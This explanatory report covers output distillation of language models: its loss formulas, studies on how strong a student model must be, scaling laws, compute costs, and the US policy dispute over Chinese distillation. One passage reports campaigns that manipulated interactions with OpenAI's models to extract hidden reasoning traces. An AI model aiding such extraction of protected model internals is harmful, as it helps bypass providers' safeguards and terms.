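# Whether distillation needs a strong student model, and whether it can ever overtake the frontier

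## What is output distillation, and what does the claim say?

Output distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions and tasks, stores its responses, and trains the student to write similar text. The developer only needs to be able to prompt the teacher and doesn't need access to its internals. "Distillation" now usually means output distillation, although the word originally had a narrower meaning.

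The practice is common. Black Forest Labs, an image-generation company, distilled its premium model into smaller ones, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for making custom versions of its models. Both examples come from *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

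Distillation became a political issue when American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of doing it without permission and on a vast scale. Much of the argument since then rests on a common belief that distillation helps only a developer that already has a capable model and a lot of computing power, and that such a developer can use it to follow the leader closely but never to overtake.

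### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which takes in a customer's prompt and returns the model's reply.

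Training starts with pretraining. The model processes an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet, and an algorithm keeps shifting the weights so that the tokens that really came next receive a higher probability. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the quantity that this process minimises as

L_lm = average over all positions of −log p(actual next token | text so far)

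If the training text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 50% after the word "is", the loss at that position is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At 90%, the loss would be 0.11. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but doesn't consistently answer questions or follow instructions.

Developers then refine the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, they apply the same loss to a much smaller set of good example answers, so that the model learns to produce similar answers. The set for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, still held 20 billion tokens, according to Nathan Lambert, who worked on it, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In reinforcement learning, developers give the model hard problems without answers to copy.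 The model writes its own attempts and is rewarded for those that succeed, for instance when a program passes its tests. Training then makes the successful strategies more likely. Researchers call this on-policy training because the text comes from the model being trained.

CNAS explains that each of these stages helps the next. After fine-tuning, a model can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it earns rewards on harder material and learns better strategies. Developers can then use the finished model's answers in pretraining its successor.

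A teacher can help at several points in this loop. Its answers, its reasoning traces (the step-by-step working that many models write before they answer), and the scenarios and tasks it generates can all serve as text for pretraining or fine-tuning. It can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, or remove duplicates and errors from data that the distiller already has. Lambert thinks that most distillation is unglamorous data processing of this last sort.

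### What the student learns from

The word "distillation" goes back to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. In their method the student matches the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the possible answers, including the wrong ones. For a language model these are token probabilities, the teacher's full distribution over what could come next. Lu and Liu combine this kind of matching with ordinary pretraining in a single loss:

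L = (1 − a) · L_lm + a · KL(teacher ‖ student), with a between 0 and 1

The first term is the pretraining loss from above, which trains the student to predict the actual text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the student's distribution differs from the teacher's. At each position it is the sum, over every token v, of q(v) · log(q(v)/p(v)), where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

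In the Canberra example, the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The divergence is about 0.37, and with a = 0.5 the whole loss is about 0.53. The teacher adds information about how plausible each alternative is, which the sentence itself lacks, and a sets how much that information counts. At a = 0 the student trains in the ordinary way, and at a = 1 it is trained only to match the teacher, whichever token really came next. Lu and Liu tried six values of a from 0.2 to 1 on small models and found that pure imitation was generally worse than a mixture.

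Training on the teacher's text alone is cruder than training on its probabilities, but much more widely available. Practitioners call the probabilities soft labels and the finished text hard labels. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview on the main hosting site for open models, gives DeepSeek's R1-Distill models as an example of training on hard labels. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, fine-tuned compact Qwen and Llama models on reasoning traces from its larger model R1.

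Mathematically the two methods have the same target. If the student trains on text that the teacher has sampled from its own probabilities, the expected loss per token is

H(teacher) + KL(teacher ‖ student)

where H, the entropy of the teacher's distribution, is a quantity that the student cannot change. Pushing the loss down therefore pushes the divergence down too. The difference lies in how much each token conveys. One reply contains the word "Canberra" and no trace of the 8% for Sydney, which would emerge only after dozens of repetitions. In return the distiller can be selective. It chooses the prompts, and it can discard wrong answers before training, in which case the student's target is a better-than-average sample of the teacher's work.

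The teacher can also act as a grader. The student attempts a task, and the teacher's judgement of the attempt becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. How much this helps depends on the task. CNAS points out that verifying "1 + 2 = 3" doesn't require a capable model, but judging whether someone has converted an entire codebase into another programming language with every interconnected feature intact requires a very capable one. On-policy distillation goes further by using the teacher's probabilities to correct the student's own output token by token.

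### What a closed service lets through

A customer of a closed model receives text, which is enough for training on the model's answers and for grading, since a grade is also text. But knowledge distillation in the technical sense, which requires matching the teacher's probability distributions, is impossible through an API, according to Interconnects, because the provider does not expose the necessary information. Token-by-token on-policy distillation fails for the same reason. A developer that wants token probabilities has to use an open-weight teacher or one of its own models.

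Many American providers also hide the reasoning traces and show only the final answer, sometimes with a summary. This protection is imperfect. CNAS warned in June 2026 that carefully built prompts could still get models to reveal their reasoning. Sokhansanj, writing in July, saw no evidence that distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning or token probabilities. That assessment needs revising, at least for the reasoning, because OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from the end of September, describes an operation that had targeted this protected material since early July. The operators manipulated their interactions with the model, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

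An API makes distillation possible, but providers' terms of service have long barred customers from doing it for competitive purposes. Lambert knows of no action against smaller model builders. Sokhansanj argues that breaking such terms differs from stealing a model, because the distiller downloads neither weights nor source code and the teacher remains a black box. In his reading of American law, the real legal risk comes from using false identities and getting around access blocks.

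### The claim in its official form

The American government has endorsed part of the claim. On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a memorandum to the heads of executive departments and agencies, which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises. OSTP's *Science* page lists it as NSTM-4, "Memorandum on Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". OSTP wrote that models produced by covert, unauthorised distillation campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) quotes this passage and the next sentence, in which OSTP concedes that foreign developers can still release products that look comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

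OSTP's statement is narrower than the popular belief because it was comparing a student with its own teacher, which need not be the best model in existence. The remark about cost also fits poorly with the idea that distillation helps only those who already have a lot of computing power.

Later statements put more stress on speed. CNAS describes distillation as a reliable way for China to remain "an even faster follower". In their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of Chinese companies' development strategy and credit it with much shorter timelines and lower costs. They also call it a threat to American technological leadership. It is hard to see how a method that can only produce followers would threaten that leadership, unless following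 closely enough is itself the threat.

Some informed observers reject the strong version of the claim. Lambert considers it unlikely, but far from impossible, that a model built with distilled data could pass the American frontier. The day after the memorandum, Lebovic wrote in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) that OSTP's sentence had been true a few months earlier but no longer consistently held.

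### Four claims in one

People on both sides often argue past each other because the belief bundles together four statements:

1. A weak student gains little from a strong teacher.
2. A distiller still needs a great deal of computing power of its own.
3. A distiller cannot end up ahead of the leader.
4. Stealing a model's weights would therefore add much to what a rival can already get by distilling.

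Any of these claims could be true while others are false. For example, if every beginner could distil cheaply and well but none ever overtook the frontier, the claim that distillation can't take the lead would be true, and the claim that it needs a strong student and much compute would be false.

The claim about weak students concerns how good a model must already be before a teacher's answers help it much. One piece of evidence people cite is the capacity gap, the finding that a teacher too far above its student can teach it worse than a weaker teacher would. But a need for a strong student would not by itself shut out poorer developers, because anyone can download a strong open-weight base model that someone else paid to pretrain.

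Computing power is a separate issue. A developer needs it for pretraining, for generating training data, for the many attempts a model must write during reinforcement learning, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users. Distillation moves some of the data generation onto the teacher's servers, which is why CNAS counts it as a relief for Chinese developers who are short of chips. Working out how much computing power the developer still needs requires actual figures, because a general statement that distillation takes little or a lot of computing power doesn't give the amount.

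The frontier consists of the most capable models in existence at a given time. The public frontier includes only released models, so a company can top every public ranking and still trail a rival's internal model. A follower's lag is the time since the frontier first reached the follower's current level of capability. For example, a model that matches in December what the best models could do in June has a lag of six months. The lag depends on how capability is measured. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale.

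Leapfrogging means going from behind the leader to ahead of the leader's best current model. Beating one's teacher is easier, because the leader keeps improving while the student trains. In Lebovic's own example, the Chinese model GLM 5.1 outperformed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from which its makers had allegedly distilled it, on his private test of ten hacking scenarios, but it trailed the newer Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If OSTP's sentence were true without exception, distillation alone could never put anyone in the lead. But students might regularly beat their teachers and still never catch the leader, so a counterexample to the memorandum is not necessarily a case of leapfrogging.

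The claim about theft bears most directly on security, and its "therefore" rests on some unstated assumptions. A thief with the weights immediately has the model's full performance, along with its token probabilities and hidden reasoning, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. How much that adds depends on how far behind distillation would have left the thief, how soon the leader replaces the stolen model, and whether the thief has the inference compute to run it at scale. The weights would keep some value even if distillers could catch up, because a stolen model can itself be used as a teacher, with nothing withheld. CNAS regards distillation as a way around the defences that American companies have built to protect their weights. This is a worry only if a model's outputs already carry a good part of what a thief would want.

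## How strong must the student model be?

As early as 2019, Cho and Hariharan reported that distillation can suffer when the teacher is far more capable than the student. This limit became commercially important in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Several groups had fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results nearly matched the original. Vicuna's developers put the quality of their model at 90% of ChatGPT's. If such figures had held up, the student's strength would hardly have mattered, and no company could have kept a technical lead for long once it sold access to its model.

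### Imitating ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked these reports by training their own imitation models. They used a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion. (Parameters are a model's weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size.) They fine-tuned these models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Most of it was text that users had already posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, so the team hardly had to query ChatGPT.

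About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which, and judged around 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good. But the students did no better than their base models on three benchmarks: MMLU, which consists of exam questions from many subjects; HumanEval, a programming test; and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. More imitation data didn't help. The 13-billion-parameter model dropped from 20% to 15% on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%.

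The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. After training on the full data, they wrote a list 81% of the time when ChatGPT did, compared with 13% for plain LLaMA. GPT-4 judged 98% of their answers to have an authoritative tone, up from 57%. Crowd workers without expertise or much time could easily miss that a confident, well-organised answer was wrong.

Narrow imitation worked much better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained the models on those alone. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 17% to 22%, and the 13-billion-parameter model's rose from 20% to 27%. ChatGPT scored 31%, so the smaller model closed 36% of its gap with ChatGPT and the larger one closed 64%. The stronger student learned more from the same data, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

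Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, while fine-tuning teaches it to use that knowledge. Their imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than a pretraining set, so they thought it unreasonable to expect it to supply the knowledge a model lacked. They advised open developers to build better base models rather than collect more imitation data. They also concluded that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the other's model without paying for expensive fine-tuning data, which is just as relevant to distillation between rival companies.

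This supports the first part of the popular claim, at least for 2023 methods. The team used only supervised fine-tuning on fairly casual conversations and acknowledged that better ways of collecting data or using the teacher might change the result.

### What reasoning traces changed

In September 2024 OpenAI launched o1, the first model to write long reasoning traces. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and left its traces visible. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that on a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8%, while the older GPT-4o wrote 711 and solved 24.7%.

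Short answers give a student model mainly conclusions. If the student lacks the knowledge behind them, it can learn little except their style. A reasoning trace contains the intermediate steps, checks and abandoned attempts, so it demonstrates a procedure. A computer can also check the answers to mathematics and programming problems, so the distiller can discard every trace that ends in a wrong answer.

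Students still seem to learn a kind of style from reasoning traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the tokens whose probability changed most after training on traces were expressions such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Such words add little to a chat answer, but in a mathematical solution "wait" often introduces a check, and a model that has learned to check its work may reach the right answer with knowledge it already had. If so, the success of reasoning traces is compatible with what Gudibande and colleagues believed about fine-tuning. The traces would bring out more of what a student knows, and a student that knows little would still be at a disadvantage.

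### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with R1 and used them to fine-tune six open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It used no reinforcement learning on the students, so the results show what copying alone can do. The table gives their scores on three benchmarks, with the share of R1's own score in brackets. AIME is a hard American mathematics competition for school students, MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

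| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% (36%) | 83.9% (86%) | 33.8% (47%) |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% (70%) | 92.8% (95%) | 49.1% (69%) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% (63%) | 89.1% (92%) | 49.0% (69%) |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% (87%) | 93.9% (97%) | 59.1% (83%) |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% (91%) | 94.3% (97%) | 62.1% (87%) |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% (88%) | 94.5% (97%) | 65.2% (91%) |
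| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion parameters and scores 91% as high as R1 on AIME. The smallest student scores only 36% as high as R1 on AIME but 86% as high on MATH-500, so a student can be strong enough for one kind of mathematics and much too weak for another.

These shares can be misleading. The smallest student gets 86% of R1's score on MATH-500, but it makes six times as many errors (16.1% versus 2.7%). GPQA scores also overstate what weak models can do, because each question has four options and guessing yields 25%. If only the points above chance count, the smallest student keeps 19% of R1's performance and the 32-billion-parameter student 80%. AIME 2024 had just 30 problems, so the three largest students' scores on it differ by less than one problem.

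Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o (9.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0%) on AIME, although both had been leading commercial models not long before. On GPQA it trailed both by a wide margin. This may well be because science questions require more facts, and a model of that size can't store many.

A developer can also make up for a weak student by running it several times on the same problem. When DeepSeek ran each student 64 times per problem and took the most common answer, the smallest student's score on AIME rose from 28.9% to 52.7%, and the 7-billion-parameter student reached 83.3%, the same as the 32-billion-parameter one. R1 itself gets 86.7% with majority voting. This method only works on tasks with a short final answer, where votes can be counted, and it uses more inference compute.

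Size is also an imperfect measure of strength. Llama with 70 billion parameters did no better on AIME than Qwen with 32 billion. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's work, reports that the two smallest Qwen students started from versions that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. General models of the same size would probably have done worse.

The students hadn't reached their limits either. The survey lists models that other groups later made by training these students further with reinforcement learning. The best 1.5-billion-parameter version went from 28.9% to 43.1% on AIME, and the best 7-billion-parameter version went from 55.5% to 69.8%, level with DeepSeek's own student of twice the size. The training recipe is therefore partly responsible for the students' apparent limits in the table.

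DeepSeek's failures also suggest that a small model learns more with a teacher than without one, though it may gain less from the teacher than a big model does. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning without a teacher on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. They made no meaningful progress on AIME and began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only from 32 billion parameters upwards, and even there a distilled student beat the model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

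### When a better teacher gives worse results

The R1 results compare students of different sizes under one teacher. Li and colleagues also varied the teacher. They fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores on five mathematics benchmarks. One comparison tested long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, against short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. The other tested solutions from Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters against solutions from the 3-billion-parameter version. A positive number in the table means that the longer traces, or the larger teacher, produced the better student.

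| Student | Long minus short traces | Large minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama, 1 billion | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama, 3 billion | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama, 70 billion | +3.8 | +4.3 |

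Small students did better with short solutions, and the smallest also did better with the small teacher. Long solutions become more effective once the student has somewhere between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the large teacher becomes more effective at a slightly smaller student size. Both reversals are instances of the capacity gap.

Li and colleagues suspected that small models lack knowledge of the subject, because a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen specialised in mathematics showed a much smaller gap than its general counterpart. They also found that base models had more trouble than models already trained to follow instructions.

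These results seem to conflict with DeepSeek's smallest student, which learned well from the long traces of a far larger teacher. But that student started from a mathematical base model and was trained on 800,000 samples, while Li and colleagues used solutions to 7,500 problems. The amount of training greatly affects the capacity gap.

### The distillation scaling law

The most systematic work on this question is *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple and Oxford. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's quality, measured by its cross-entropy on new text. This is the same loss that pretraining minimises, so lower is better.

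For ordinary training without a teacher, the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens follows

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest shrinks as the model or its training data grows. For a distilled student the formula becomes

L_S = L_T + (1/L_T^c₀) · (1 + (L_T/(d₁·L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁·f₁) · (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

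The variables are:

- L_S, the student's loss after distillation;
- L_T, the teacher's loss;
- N_S, the number of parameters in the student, leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary;
- D_S, the number of tokens on which the student learns from the teacher;
- L̃_S, the loss that the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, which the first formula supplies;
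- c₀, c₁, d₁, f₁, A′, B′, α′, β′ and γ′, constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to 697 training runs.

The formula starts from the teacher's loss and adds a penalty for imperfect imitation. The last bracket makes the penalty smaller for students with more parameters or data. The two middle factors depend on the teacher. The first grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher has a more intricate distribution to copy. The second falls steeply towards zero when the teacher is weak compared with what the student could learn alone. The student then copies the teacher almost perfectly and ends up with about the same loss.

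Improving the teacher therefore lowers the starting point but also raises the penalty. For a student with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the published constants give a student loss of about 2.32 with a teacher at a loss of 2.2, and 2.26 with a better teacher at 1.8. A much better teacher at 1.4 gives 2.35, worse than either. The two better teachers are stronger than any that Busbridge and colleagues trained, so these numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve, but the team observed the same reversal in its experiments.

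A simplified model helps to explain the reversal. Suppose that teacher and student each approximate a target by adding up weighted building blocks, with a limit on the total weight, and that the teacher has more blocks than the student. As the teacher uses more blocks, it has to reduce the weight on the simpler ones it shares with the student. The student copies those reduced weights but doesn't have the additional blocks to compensate. Busbridge and colleagues proved that in this setting the student's error first falls and then rises as the teacher adds blocks. They also ran an experiment with small networks in which they kept the teacher's size fixed and gave it more training data, and the student eventually got worse there too. So the gap depends on how much more completely the teacher has learned the task, and the teacher's size is only one cause of that.

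Busbridge and colleagues' law also shows when distillation beats ordinary training. The student's training budget must stay below a threshold that grows with the student's size, and the teacher must already exist or have other uses. If a developer has to build a teacher just to train one student, it does better to use all the computing power to train the student directly. A company that distils a rival's model always meets the second condition, because the rival has already trained the teacher.

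For the same student of 1 billion parameters and a teacher with a loss of 2.0, distillation has a clear advantage on a small training budget but not on a large one. After 20 billion tokens, the constants give a student loss of about 2.28 with distillation and 2.37 with ordinary training. After a trillion tokens, both methods give about 2.14.

The advantage fades because a teacher changes how fast a student learns, but not its ultimate capacity. The teacher's probabilities convey more per token than plain text does, which helps most when tokens are scarce. With enough text, a student trained without a teacher will find the best solution its size allows. A distilled student reaches that solution only if the teacher suits it perfectly. Otherwise, the teacher's errors and the difficulty of copying it hold the student back. Large models take longer to reach their limit, so distillation helps them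 for longer.

How much a weak student can gain from distillation therefore depends on why it is weak. A student that has had little training can gain a lot from a teacher, but one that is weak because it is small can only improve to a low limit, even with a stronger teacher.

It is unclear how well the law carries over to output distillation. The students in the study matched the teacher's full token probabilities, which customers of a closed model cannot do. They were also trained on ordinary English web text, which is poorly suited to testing reasoning. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for training on a teacher's text, but say they cannot be sure. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise limits the fitted relationships to distillation during pretraining, but stresses that a larger training budget changes which teacher is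 best for a given student. That would help explain why DeepSeek's smallest student coped with R1 while the small models of Li and colleagues struggled with weaker teachers.

### The capacity gap in practice

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) re-examined how much the capacity gap matters in practice. It reran part of Li and colleagues' work with the original data and training settings, but also measured how good the students were before distillation. In most cases distillation had made them worse, so Li and colleagues had largely been comparing how much distillation harmed the students. The students were recent models that had already learned a lot of mathematics, and training them on a few thousand examples from a teacher of the same generation did more harm than good.

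This also undermines the remedy Li and colleagues proposed, which was to mix long and short solutions in a ratio of one to four. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9 when trained on the mix, compared with 40.3 on long solutions alone. Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute most of the apparent benefit to training settings that happened to change the student less.

They also object to the choice of data. Li and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers solved, a sensible way to isolate the quality of the explanations. But the main advantage of a stronger teacher may be that it solves problems the weaker one can't, and someone distilling a model in practice would use all of those.

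For their own test, they used the 15 of 23 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard on which teachers outscored students by more than 30 percentage points on average. Each teacher contributed every example it had solved correctly, and every student was smaller than its teacher. Distillation now helped in most cases. On the tasks where it worked consistently, they looked for the pattern expected from a capacity gap, in which a weaker teacher does better with the smallest students but loses this advantage as students grow. They found it in eight of eleven tasks when comparing Qwen teachers of 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, but in only two of ten when comparing short and long traces.

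Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the stronger teacher is the better choice when the candidates differ substantially and distillation works at all. Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion. In the comparison by size, it comes chiefly from two tasks, completing bracket sequences and sorting words alphabetically, where the larger teacher was far more accurate. Most of its advantage came from supplying 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples, and the advantage largely disappeared when the team matched the amount of data from the two teachers. Each task had only about 100 test questions, and most results come from a single training run, although repeating four tasks with three random seeds did not change the conclusions.

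The capacity gap is common among small students, but it doesn't justify choosing a weak teacher for a hard task. On the hardest problems, the strongest model may be the only one that produces correct solutions for the student to learn from.

Their experiments also suggest that a student does not need to start close to its teacher, and that one nearly as good as its teacher has little to gain from imitation. Distillation was reliable mainly on tasks where students started more than 30 points behind. It was unreliable on three tasks with gaps of 20 to 30 points, and it usually hurt performance on the mathematics benchmarks, where no gap exceeded 30 points.

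### A slope without a clear threshold

In these results, stronger students keep more of what a teacher can do, but there is no size below which distillation stops working. The nearest thing to a threshold is in Li and colleagues' data, where the best teacher under a small training budget changes once the student reaches 3 billion to 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek's student was below that range, at 1.5 billion parameters, and still learned a great deal.

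How much the student's strength matters depends on the task. It matters much less on MATH-500, where even the smallest DeepSeek student came within 14 points of R1, than on AIME, where that student fell 51 points short. It matters most for broad factual knowledge, which the imitation models of 2023 failed to acquire at all from general conversations. The claim that weak students gain little therefore holds for broad knowledge but not for narrow skills with checkable answers.

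The students in these experiments are much smaller than those in the dispute over Chinese laboratories. None has more than 70 billion parameters, and the scaling law is based on models of at most 12.6 billion. The experiments also test short problems with definite answers, whereas developers now want models that can work for hours on a software project. The smallest students lost most on the harder benchmarks, so they would probably lose even more on that kind of work. The outlook is better for large students because the capacity gap depends on the distance between student and teacher. A laboratory that has built or downloaded a strong base model starts with a student much closer to the frontier than any in these studies.

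## How much compute does a distiller still need?

A distiller needs a base model, the teacher's outputs, a fine-tuning run, and experiments to find out which outputs to use and how. Reports of very cheap distillation usually count only the fine-tuning run.

### A worked example

Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each parameter and token, the model needs about two operations to compute its prediction and four more to work out how the weights should change, as Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*. Generating text requires only the prediction, so a teacher with N parameters needs about 2 × N × D operations to generate D tokens.

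Suppose a developer pretrains a 32-billion-parameter student on 18 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for Qwen2.5, and a distiller then fine-tunes it on 4 billion tokens from a teacher.

Pretraining: 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

Fine-tuning: 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations

Fine-tuning takes 1/4,500 as much computation as pretraining. The student's size cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the two token counts.

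Four billion tokens is close to what DeepSeek used for its R1 students. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total. DeepSeek trained on them two or three times, so a more realistic ratio is between 1/2,100 and 1/1,400. Some developers now use much more. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 47.6 billion tokens for teaching a 7-billion-parameter model to reason. Processing that many tokens takes about 1/380 as much computation as pretraining the same model on 18 trillion.

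The next table converts the example into money. It assumes that an H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, rents for $2 per hour and performs 380 trillion operations per second in practice, the speed Wani and colleagues assume. The figure for the teacher's outputs comes from DeepSeek and is for chips of similar speed.

| Cost | Chip-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter base model | 2.5 million | $5 million |
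| Generating the teacher's outputs | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Fine-tuning, two or three passes | 1,200 to 1,800 | $2,400 to $3,600 |

Generating the teacher's outputs took about three to four times as many chip-hours as the training. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so by the formula, 4.3 billion tokens should take about 230 chip-hours. DeepSeek needed about twenty times that. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, and DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones.

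Wani and colleagues calculate that creating a distilled 8-billion-parameter model is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training its ordinary counterpart, Qwen3-8B, from scratch. But the distilled model started out as Qwen3-8B, so it also depended on the compute used to pretrain Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens. Distillation added only a small amount to that compute.

### The price of a teacher

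DeepSeek owned its teacher, but most distillers have to pay to use someone else's. *SERA* (2026), in which Shen, Tormoen and colleagues describe a series of coding models they built, lists the prices they used: $15 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $2.20 for GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. At those prices, a training set the size of DeepSeek's would cost about $65,000 from Claude and $9,500 from GLM-4.6, not counting prompts or discarded answers.

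Examples of agents completing tasks are more expensive. An agent solves a task in many steps, and the provider charges for the growing conversation each time the model rereads it. Shen and colleagues estimate that a 32,000-token coding example took 35 calls to the teacher, which reread about 749,000 tokens in total. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher, producing one such example cost 47 cents, while training on it cost 6 cents.

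Simpler material can be very cheap to generate. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) reports spending about $75 on 5,000 conversations written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. By comparison, *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) budgets $13,000 for 10,000 examples annotated by people.

At the other extreme, generating data can take about as much compute as pretraining. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the synthetic data for Olmo 3 at about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, including filtering out prompts that were too easy. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), training the main 32-billion-parameter model used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, or 1.4 million GPU-hours, and cost $2.75 million. Frontier's AMD chips are older and slower than H100s, so the hours aren't directly comparable, but the two amounts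 of compute are of the same order.

Some developers conclude that a teacher isn't worth using. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) points out that the strongest teachers cost the most, and that on-policy distillation from R1 would take at least one extra server to run the teacher. Its developers instead trained a small mathematics model with reinforcement learning alone, for $26,000.

### Finding out what works

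Once a distiller has the outputs, it has to find a way to make them useful. Lambert writes in Interconnects that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. He considers this kind of distillation "fundamentally a research problem".

Finding a good recipe for distillation can take many experiments. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 for *OpenThoughts* to find the best way to build a set of reasoning examples. In each one, they generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, changing one thing at a time, such as the source of the questions, the filters or the teacher. They then used the best recipe to build a final set of 1.2 million examples. In total, the experiments processed about 26 times as many examples as the final set contained.

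Several results went against common practice. Discarding answers that looked wrong brought no significant improvement. Sampling up to 16 answers per question helped, and so did taking questions from one or two good sources instead of many. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than R1 despite scoring lower on the benchmarks.

Guha and colleagues' research raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score on the 2025 AIME competition from 38.7% to 53.3%, using a dataset only a fifth larger than their previous one of about a million examples. They published the data and the recipe, so later distillers can use both without repeating the experiments.

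Commercial developers also spend most of their research compute budgets on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

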